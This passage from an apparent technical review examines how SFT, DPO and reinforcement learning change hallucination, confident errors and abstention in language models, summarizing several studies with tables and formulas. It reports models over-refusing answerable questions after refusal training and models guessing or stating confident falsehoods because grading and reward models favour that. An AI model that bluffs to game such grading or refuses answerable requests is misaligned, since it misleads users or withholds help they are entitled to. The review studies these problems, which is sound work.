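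FLAME does not check for the base model's own mistakes, so they end up in the training data. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from the human answers instead. They split each answer into single claims, measure how confident the base model is in each one, and treat the quarter with the lowest confidence as uncertain. Removing those claims before training made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful but less helpful. Adding especially helpful examples had the opposite effect. With one full dataset, this raised the helpfulness score from 15.6 to 26.3 and lowered the share of true claims in biographies from 50.2% to 46.8%.

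To avoid this trade-off, the paper's main method, UNIT, leaves the answer intact and appends a list of the claims the model is unsure of. The list was a poor guide to which claims were false. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims it flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged, was between 50% and 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Even the best possible threshold on the same confidence measure would have reached only about 62%.

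Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, propose two further methods. Evidence Rewrite takes the base model's own answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and drops those without support. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim. A stronger model writes five different questions about the claim, the base model answers each question twice, and the stronger model compares the answers with the claim. The claim stays if

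- at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it, and
- no more than two of them get an answer that contradicts it.

Suppose a training answer dates the spread of coffee drinking to the 15th century. If the answers to three questions support the date and the answer to one contradicts it, the date stays. If only one answer supports it, the stronger model rewrites the passage without the date. If too little remains to answer the prompt, a refusal replaces the training answer. For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed this check.

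### What Recall Rewrite gained on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen 3 4B on the same 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced instruction set. They replaced UNIT with its variant that deletes uncertain claims. Each model then wrote biographies of 500 people, and a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

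| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
| UNIT's filter | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model declined to write half of the biographies and stated about half as many true facts. The model became more cautious, making about 2,500 fewer supported claims and about 7,000 fewer unsupported ones.

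Part of the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% must also come from a change in which people the Recall Rewrite model wrote about. Becker and colleagues report that it refused almost exclusively where the standard model had hallucinated. The remaining people were presumably better known, and the standard model would probably have scored above 36% on them too. Each biography contained about 10 supported claims, as with the standard model, and about 8 unsupported ones instead of 18. Comparing the two models on the same 248 people would show how much of that drop comes from more careful writing. The FActScore, which rose from 34.1 to 76.4, is even less informative because it counts every refusal as fully supported.

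Although UNIT's filter came second, it removed about a third of the unsupported claims while hardly changing the number of supported claims and refusals. It also beat standard SFT on both the number and the share of supported claims in a second test on 500 varied subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page. FLAME did no better than standard SFT on biographies here, perhaps because a model with 4 billion parameters makes more mistakes in the answers it writes for itself than Llama 2 70B did.

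A separate experiment by Becker and colleagues better isolates the effect of unknown claims. It varied the share of known claims in the training answers but kept the prompts the same, including 302 whose training answer was a refusal.

| Known share of claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account. When the training answers contain only known claims, the model learns only to refuse when it doesn't know something, but when half of the claims are unknown, it also learns to answer in such cases. The effect is not linear, since reducing the share of known claims from 50% to zero changed little. The answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, which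 may have affected the results.

The Recall Rewrite model was sometimes too cautious. On RefuNQ, which mixes ordinary questions with versions that mention invented things, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after standard SFT. But Becker and colleagues' precision figures imply that it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from about 24% after standard SFT. In an instruction-following test, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, for which the limits of its knowledge hardly matter.

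### Training models to say "I don't know"

A developer can also keep the unknown questions and train the model to admit that it doesn't know the answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer every training question once before fine-tuning. It then adds "I am sure" to the training answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This version always keeps the correct answer, so it still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, but followed by "I am unsure". Another version replaces these answers with an expression of uncertainty.

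Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than ordinary models were on all questions, but this comparison favors R-Tuning because its models could skip questions. A fairer measure ranks all answers by the model's confidence and is higher when the correct ones come first. On that measure, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score from 51.9 to 68.9 on MMLU subjects seen in training. It also helped in most other comparisons, although on one set of unfamiliar subjects LLaMA-7B did worse than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

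Gekhman and colleagues tried the replacement version on PaLM 2-S, using a training set in which half the examples were unknown to the model. They report the share of test questions answered and the accuracy on those answers. The outcomes below are calculated from these two figures, as percentages of all test questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best stopping point | 43 | 57 | 0 |
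| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best stopping point | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At the best stopping point, the relabelled data prevented about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also made the model refuse about 7 questions that it would have answered correctly (over-refusals). Accuracy on the questions that the model answered remained at 61.8% and no longer fell with longer training, so the new labels also seem to have prevented most of the damage from training on unknown facts.

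Giving a model documents can make over-refusal worse. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that models given only irrelevant documents tended to refuse questions they could answer from memory, and that R-Tuning made this worse. This is probably because R-Tuning labels questions by what the model knows without documents, so training never covers cases where the model knows the answer but the documents are useless. Zhou and colleagues reduced over-refusal by putting helpful and irrelevant documents in the training prompts and using a refusal as the target response only when neither the model nor the documents had the answer. Better refusals did not always raise overall accuracy.

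### Errors that resemble correct recall

Refusal training works only if the model can distinguish errors from correct answers before it responds. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that for some errors it largely can't. A model that has never encountered Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a guess with little connection to her. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, an association that would give the right answer to a question about where he studied.

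Cheang and colleagues separated these cases in Llama 3 8B by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as an associated hallucination if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Of 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated. These made up 14% of all answers about famous subjects, compared with 1% for the most obscure.

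The two kinds of error look different inside the model. A classifier using the model's final internal state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For associated errors, the score was 0.69. Associated errors are similar to correct answers partly by definition, since both depend heavily on the subject's name. But the researchers also found this similarity when they disturbed parts of the computation that the definition doesn't involve.

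They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 errors of one kind, relabelled as refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The table shows the share of new questions each model refused.

| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused most questions that led to such errors, but it refused questions that led to associated errors no more often than those it answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate to only 33%. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between associated errors and correct recall, which leaves the model no common pattern to learn. The test used 200 questions of each kind and simple sentence completions, so the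 exact rates may not carry over to longer answers or larger models. The results suggest that refusal training works best on obscure subjects and is likely to leave confident errors about famous people in place.

### Unknown facts in safety data

The SFT loss is the same whether an example is meant to teach trivia, style or safety. A bare refusal teaches almost no facts, but a refusal that cites a law, or a safe completion that names a regulation, a drug interaction or a helpline, may teach several. If a person or a stronger model wrote the response, the model being trained may not know some of those facts, and it could learn to supply plausible regulations whether or not it knows any.

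Examples the model writes itself should carry less of this risk, as in FLAME, but only if it writes them without outside help. Deliberative alignment gives the model a policy to consult while writing the examples, then removes the policy from the prompts before training. Lin and colleagues did something similar with retrieved documents, and their model became slightly less accurate. A policy is probably easier to learn than a collection of biographies because the same rules recur across many examples.

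None of these experiments used safety data. Gekhman, Kang, Cheang and their colleagues trained models on short factual questions, while Kaplan, Lin, Becker and their colleagues also used general instruction sets. No published study appears to have varied the share of unknown facts in safety demonstrations and measured the effect on hallucination. The effect might be small, since safety examples are often a minor part of the SFT mixture and Gekhman and colleagues found little harm from unknown facts when training stopped early. A developer could test this by applying Recall Rewrite or UNIT's filter to only the safety examples, then training one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the edited ones. The developer could then compare the two copies' false claims, abstentions and responses to harmful requests.

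## Does preference training make wrong answers more confident?

The experiments on SFT mostly counted wrong answers without considering the probability the model assigned to them. That probability matters to anyone who uses it to filter a model's output. Suppose a program accepts an answer only if the model assigned it a probability of at least 0.95, and sends the rest to a person. The program would catch a false birthday that the model assigned a probability of 0.4, but accept one assigned 0.97. Preference training could make such confident errors more common, because judges may prefer an assertive false answer to a hesitant true one.

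### InstructGPT's mixed results

The early evidence comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 through SFT followed by RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors check answers to customers' prompts. In tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should only use information from the supplied text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

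That comparison leaves out the SFT-only model, which is included in the charts in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

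The RLHF model made up information more often than the model trained with SFT alone. The announcement gives its rate as 17.2% and the paper gives 21%, both more than twice the SFT model's rate. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the RLHF model scored twice as high as the SFT model. Whether RLHF made the model less truthful therefore depends on the kind of falsehood.

The instructions to the contractors may explain part of the rise. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The reward model could therefore learn to score a fuller answer above a more accurate one. The SFT model may also have looked good because it wrote less, since a very short summary has little room for invention. In a separate test of toxicity, people rated it the least toxic of the models but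 also the worst at continuing the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its responses were very short or degenerate.

RLHF did little to reduce toxicity beyond what SFT had achieved. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions.

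### GPT-4's calibration

None of these figures measure confidence, but OpenAI compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy using the expected calibration error. Researchers calculate this by grouping a model's answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

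The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy on a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the two, called the calibration error, was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after it. The model doesn't seem to have lost knowledge in post-training, since its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

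An average gap of seven points is modest, and multiple-choice questions don't show what happens when a model has to come up with a name itself. The comparison also covers GPT-4's post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues published a larger comparison that used open questions. They took five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and the post-trained version of each, and asked all ten models 22,267 factual questions from two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each answer they calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

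p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An error counted as confident if p̄ was at least 0.95, which is a slightly looser standard than it sounds. If a model writes "Saskatoon" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, p̄ is 0.96, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.88.

The table gives the counts for each base model and then for its post-trained version. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of answers above the threshold that were wrong.

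| Model | All wrong answers | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10,622 → 12,971 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12,036 → 13,761 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,947 → 12,090 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 9,423 → 11,652 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10,668 → 12,512 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, while the total number of wrong answers rose by only 14% to 24%. The multiples are large partly because the base models made few confident errors. Confident correct answers also became more common, for example rising from 2,378 to 4,133 in Mistral-7B. The last column is more useful to someone who filters answers by confidence. Among answers above the threshold, at most one in 25 was wrong with the base models, compared with about one in four with three of the post-trained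 models.

Raising the threshold helps only a little. Discarding the least probable fifth of the post-trained Mistral's confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%. Asking again doesn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers with some randomness, Mistral repeated the same false answer about 68% of the time. Agreement between samples was barely better than chance at separating its confident errors from its confident correct answers.

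The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Mistral-7B's confident errors rise from 97 to 1,366 after post-training in the main results, but from 63 to 1,630 in a breakdown by dataset. Qwen3-8B's increase is 35-fold in one place and tenfold in another. Mistral's overall accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training in the main results but rises on both datasets in the breakdown. Confident errors rise at least tenfold in every version, so the direction of that change looks solid, but the rise in all wrong answers does not.

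### How much of the increase comes from the prompt?

The base and post-trained models got different prompts. The prompt for the base models had an instruction to give only the name, then two worked examples (the author of *1984* and the capital of France), then the question. The prompt for the post-trained models put the instruction and question inside their chat template, the standard wrapper that marks which text comes from the user, and had no worked examples.

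Huang and colleagues therefore tested three post-trained models again without the template. The table gives the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. About half of the 1,567 confident errors that post-training added in Mistral remained without the template, compared with about a third of those added in Qwen and about a seventh in Llama. These figures don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the parameters account for most of the effect.

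The test without the template is also flawed. The paper describes the prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but its appendix shows only the bare question, with no instruction or worked examples. Worked examples show the model what format to use, which tends to concentrate probability on one wording, so the post-trained models might have made more confident errors with them. A fair comparison would give both versions exactly the same text. This one leaves open how much of the difference comes from the prompt and how much from the parameters.

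### What each stage of training adds

Comparing base and finished models can't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Tülu 3 makes this easier to study because its developers released the model after each stage. Its answers were also about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length shouldn't distort p̄.

| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | Confident and correct | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
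|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.5% | 63 (0.3%) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 258 (1.2%) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 (2.8%) | 12% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 852 (3.8%) | 13% |

DPO added 363 confident errors, more than SFT (195) or reinforcement learning (231), though SFT caused the largest proportional increase. So preference training made wrong answers more confident here, but SFT before it and reinforcement learning after it did too.

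The study's other sequence, from Mistral-7B to a chat model called Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. These counts don't show that DPO alone caused the increase, because most of the apparent fall after SFT was a change in writing style. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" often have probabilities of 0.7 to 0.85, which pull the mean below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

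### Why DPO might widen the margin

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which never reaches zero and so keeps rewarding a wider margin. If Δ is the difference between the two log ratios in that loss, the slope of the loss is

dL/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

This is negative for every finite Δ. If the model never learned a fact, the reference model gives two answers about it similar, low probabilities, and the model has no stored knowledge that favours either one. According to Huang and colleagues, training can then reduce the loss only by enlarging the raw scores, which makes the model more certain without teaching it the fact.

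Confident errors in DPO-trained Mistral-7B were examined by converting the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. The top two tokens had almost equal scores through about the first 85% of the layers. In the last few layers, the gap grew to more than 4 points, which makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But the same late jump occurred when the model was confident and right, and in the base model's rare confident errors. The jump shows where certainty appears in the network, but it doesn't identify DPO as the cause.

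The theoretical argument also has gaps. The slope never reaches zero, but it becomes tiny. σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.018 when the scaled margin βΔ is 4, and 0.0003 when it is 8. The SFT loss also keeps falling until the target token has a probability of one. Huang and colleagues reply that people phrase things in many ways, which keeps the probabilities of words in SFT data from approaching one. That may be true of a conversational explanation, but it is less convincing for a one-word answer.

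A larger gap is that Δ compares two whole answers in the training data, while a confident error depends on the scores of competing tokens in response to a new question. Δ can grow without making wrong answers more confident, for instance when training makes the rejected answer far less likely and changes nothing else. Experiments are needed to determine whether Δ and confidence in wrong answers grow together in practice.

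### A cap on the margin

The proposed remedy, Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO, stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough:

L = −log σ( min(βΔ, M_max) ), where M_max = M₀ · exp(−γ · H / log |V|)

H is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token, which measures how widely the probability is spread, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The paper's main settings are M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1. If the reference model is certain of its first token, H is zero and the cap is 3.8. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so log |V| is about 10.4, and an entropy of 3.1 lowers the cap to about 2.8. Once βΔ passes the cap, the loss is flat and the pair no longer changes the model.

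A scaled margin of 3.8 corresponds to a preference probability of 98%, and one of 2.8 to about 94%, so the cap removes only the weak training pressure that remains after the model has learned a pair well. First-token entropy is also a crude measure of how little the model knows. A poem can begin in hundreds of acceptable ways, so its first token has high entropy even if no fact is in doubt.

### One pass and eight passes

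Huang and colleagues tested the cap by further training the post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with up to ten passes through the data.

| Passes | Confident errors: DPO | Confident errors: capped | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,615 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
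| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The paper's main result, a 35% reduction in confident errors compared with ordinary DPO, was measured after eight passes over the same 3,000 pairs, when ordinary DPO performed worst. Huang and colleagues call this a stress test, and it is far from normal practice. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%, or 39 fewer confident errors among 22,267 answers. It reached 10.8% for a Llama model that had only been through SFT, but that was a difference of 11 answers.

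One pass of ordinary DPO looks fairly harmless in the same table, adding 15 confident errors to the existing 1,615. A similar run elsewhere in the paper added 26. In the Tülu 3 checkpoints, however, DPO more than doubled the number of confident errors. The two results can both be right, since Tülu 3's DPO stage started from an SFT model and used different data, but a small experiment on a finished chat model is evidently a poor guide to the effects of a full preference stage.

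A developer may not need a new loss to get the benefit at this scale. Huang and colleagues varied β, which controls how closely the model stays to its reference. One pass of ordinary DPO produced 1,701 confident errors at β = 0.05 and 1,595 at β = 0.2, where the capped version produced 1,593. Doubling β from its usual 0.1 therefore had almost the same effect as the cap. The case for the cap is stronger in long training runs, where it also preserved accuracy. Calibration still worsened in those runs, with the capped version's expected calibration error rising from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for ordinary DPO.

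Several results don't fit well with the idea that a growing margin produces confident errors. When the researchers replaced UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF, one pass of DPO produced more confident errors (1,718 instead of 1,630), although the average gap between the top two first tokens was smaller (3.67 instead of 3.90). Qwen3-8B showed no runaway margin under DPO, and the cap made no useful difference to it, yet it had the largest increase in confident errors of any model in the main comparison. Something else in its post-training, or in how the study prompted it, must have made its wrong answers so confident.

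### Token probability and stated confidence

A model can assign a high probability to a token without expressing certainty to the user. The study's prompts called for only a name, which left no room to indicate a guess. Token probability also depends partly on wording. A base model may strongly favor one answer but still divide its probability between "Paris", "The city of Paris" and "It's Paris", while a post-trained model has learned which format the user wants. Learning the format would raise p̄ for right and wrong answers alike, but it can't fully explain the increase, because the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose.

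Abstentions may also have distorted the results. The scoring program counted any answer without the correct name or a known alias as wrong, so "I don't know" would have been an error. This probably had little effect on the confident errors, since two annotators checked 500 of them and found that 493 were false claims, such as that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. They didn't check the low-probability errors, so some of the overall rise in wrong answers could be refusals to guess.

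Huang and colleagues also tried telling models to answer "I do not know" if they weren't completely confident. They tested this on equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. On the post-trained Qwen3-8B, the instruction removed 75% of the errors but also 35% of the correct answers. On Mistral, it removed 8% of the errors and 3% of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues count Qwen's result as a failure because they require a remedy to keep at least 97% of correct answers. That requirement is reasonable for some products, but the result shows that Qwen could often decline to give answers it had assigned a probability above 0.95, which a filter based on token probability would have let through.

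RLHF can raise or lower the confidence a model states, depending on what the judges reward. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), by contrast, reports that reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of quality, so PPO taught models to state high confidence. The paper proposes either training the reward model on examples that include confidence statements or adjusting the reward according to the model's stated confidence.

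### Pairs ranked by accuracy

If judges' tastes are the problem, a developer can keep the training method and change how preferred answers are chosen. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write several answers to each prompt, either a biography or a reply to a medical question. A program split each answer into claims and scored the answer by how many were rated true. The researchers paired the answers, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred without any human labeling, and then ran ordinary DPO.

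One scoring method checked each claim against Wikipedia. The other, which used no outside source, turned the claim into a question, asked the model that question repeatedly, and gave the claim a higher score if the model kept returning the same answer.

With Wikipedia as the judge, the results for biographies by Llama 2 were as follows.

| Llama 2 7B | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Wrong share |
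|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 30% |
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25% |
| DPO on accuracy-ranked pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10% |

The share of false claims was 58% lower than in Meta's chat model, and 40% lower on medical questions. The model also made fewer false claims and more true ones than the SFT model, so it wasn't just saying less. It was trained with DPO, the same loss that Huang and colleagues blame for confident errors. This is good evidence that DPO doesn't inevitably make a model less truthful, and that training on ordinary preference pairs yields much less accuracy than DPO can achieve.

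OpenAI had used a related idea for GPT-4, on answers that should stick to a supplied text. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in a response, rewrote the response without them, and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. If the check found no hallucinations, the original and the rewrite became a comparison for the reward model. OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version, but those measures included other comparison data, so the gain can't be attributed to the rewritten pairs alone. GPT-4 was also checking its own work, so any falsehood it classified as true would have passed.

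Later work supports the importance of the data. Lin and colleagues observed that the usual alignment process often leads to more false facts, and they included factual accuracy in both the SFT and preference stages of FLAME. The HH-RLHF result also supports this, since changing only the pairs changed the number of confident errors by more than the cap did after one pass.

But accuracy-ranked pairs haven't been shown to fix overconfidence. Tian and colleagues counted false claims but didn't measure the probability the model assigned to those that remained. A model could make 60% fewer errors and assign a higher probability to each remaining one. The version without an outside source is especially likely to reinforce confident errors, because it treats consistency as a sign of truth. Mistral repeated about two-thirds of its confident errors when Huang and colleagues sampled it again, and a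 ranking based on consistency would tend to reward those answers. Checking claims against Wikipedia avoids the problem for people and places that Wikipedia covers, but it may have no page for the obscure facts that models most often invent.

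## How does reinforcement learning change guessing and abstention?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check usually marks each answer as either correct or incorrect. "I don't know" therefore receives the same reward as a false answer, and guessing can only increase the model's expected reward. The check doesn't favour a confident tone, as a human judge may.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

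A model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, that guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues (2025) state more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer. They compare language models to students who bluff on an exam because a blank earns nothing.

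Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer with invented details. A model taught to abstain therefore scores lower on most leaderboards, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can make up for that.

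Other scoring rules make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns r. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than r when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

With L = 0 and r = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should always answer. With L = 1 and r = 0, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%.

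Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (their paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds). They want this in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, not just in specialised hallucination tests. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can score best at every threshold; otherwise, a model that abstains more scores best under some penalties and one that guesses more scores best under others.

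The formula applies to a test-taker who already knows p and acts on it, but a language model in training has to learn from rewards both to estimate p and to act on it. This difference causes much of the trouble with abstention rewards.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how right-or-wrong rewards affect abstention. They used PPO to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply received no reward.

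The test used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter solvable problems so that they no longer had an answer. One original problem gives the average of a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 after one number is erased, and asks which number is missing. The altered version omits the condition that the run starts at 1, so the missing number can't be determined. After standard training, a model assumed that the run had 18 numbers and answered 37.

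After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, and the largest drops were more than 80% of the original rate. Song and colleagues call this decline in refusals the hallucination tax. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which the model was rewarded only if it refused. Each cell below gives the result of standard training, followed by the result of training with this mixture.

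| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture restored refusal in the three larger models to well above its starting level. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a competition with only 40 questions. On GSM8K, a larger set of school problems, no model lost more than five points.

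The factual results are the most surprising, since the models had trained only on mathematics, but that column covers only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% in it, and the study's answerable tests would not detect this because they were all mathematical. Two of the researchers also checked samples of the training data by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed to produce a sound unanswerable problem, so the training mixture probably rewarded some refusals of problems that the model could have solved.

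Uncontrolled comparisons on SimpleQA suggest that reinforcement learning on reasoning can leave a model unwilling to abstain but doesn't have to. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which both had extensive training of this kind, almost never abstained and had error rates of 46% and 75%. These results are often cited as a sign that the training discourages abstention. But GPT-4o, which had no such training, also rarely abstained and was wrong more often than o3, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, another reasoning model, abstained on about half of the questions.

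### How GRPO scores an abstention

Many of the proposed remedies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of answers, the checker gives each a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

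Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As in PPO, it limits the size of each update and usually adds a KL penalty to keep the model from changing too fast.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with a three-valued reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a question, and one is correct, two are abstentions and five are wrong. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so abstentions score below the mean. With the three-valued reward, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so abstentions score above the mean.

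| Group and answer | Advantage, right-or-wrong | Advantage, three-valued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 2 abstaining, 5 wrong: correct | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Abstaining | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| 4 correct, 2 abstaining, 2 wrong: correct | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Abstaining | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −1.51 |

A right-or-wrong reward gives abstentions and errors the same score, so training makes both less likely in both groups. Under the three-valued reward, training encourages abstaining on the first question and discourages it on the second. Abstention has a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same 50% threshold as before. Wei and colleagues write that a single correct answer in the group is enough to penalise abstention, but the first group contains a correct answer and abstention is still rewarded there.

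### What the three-valued reward achieved

Wei and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the true answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
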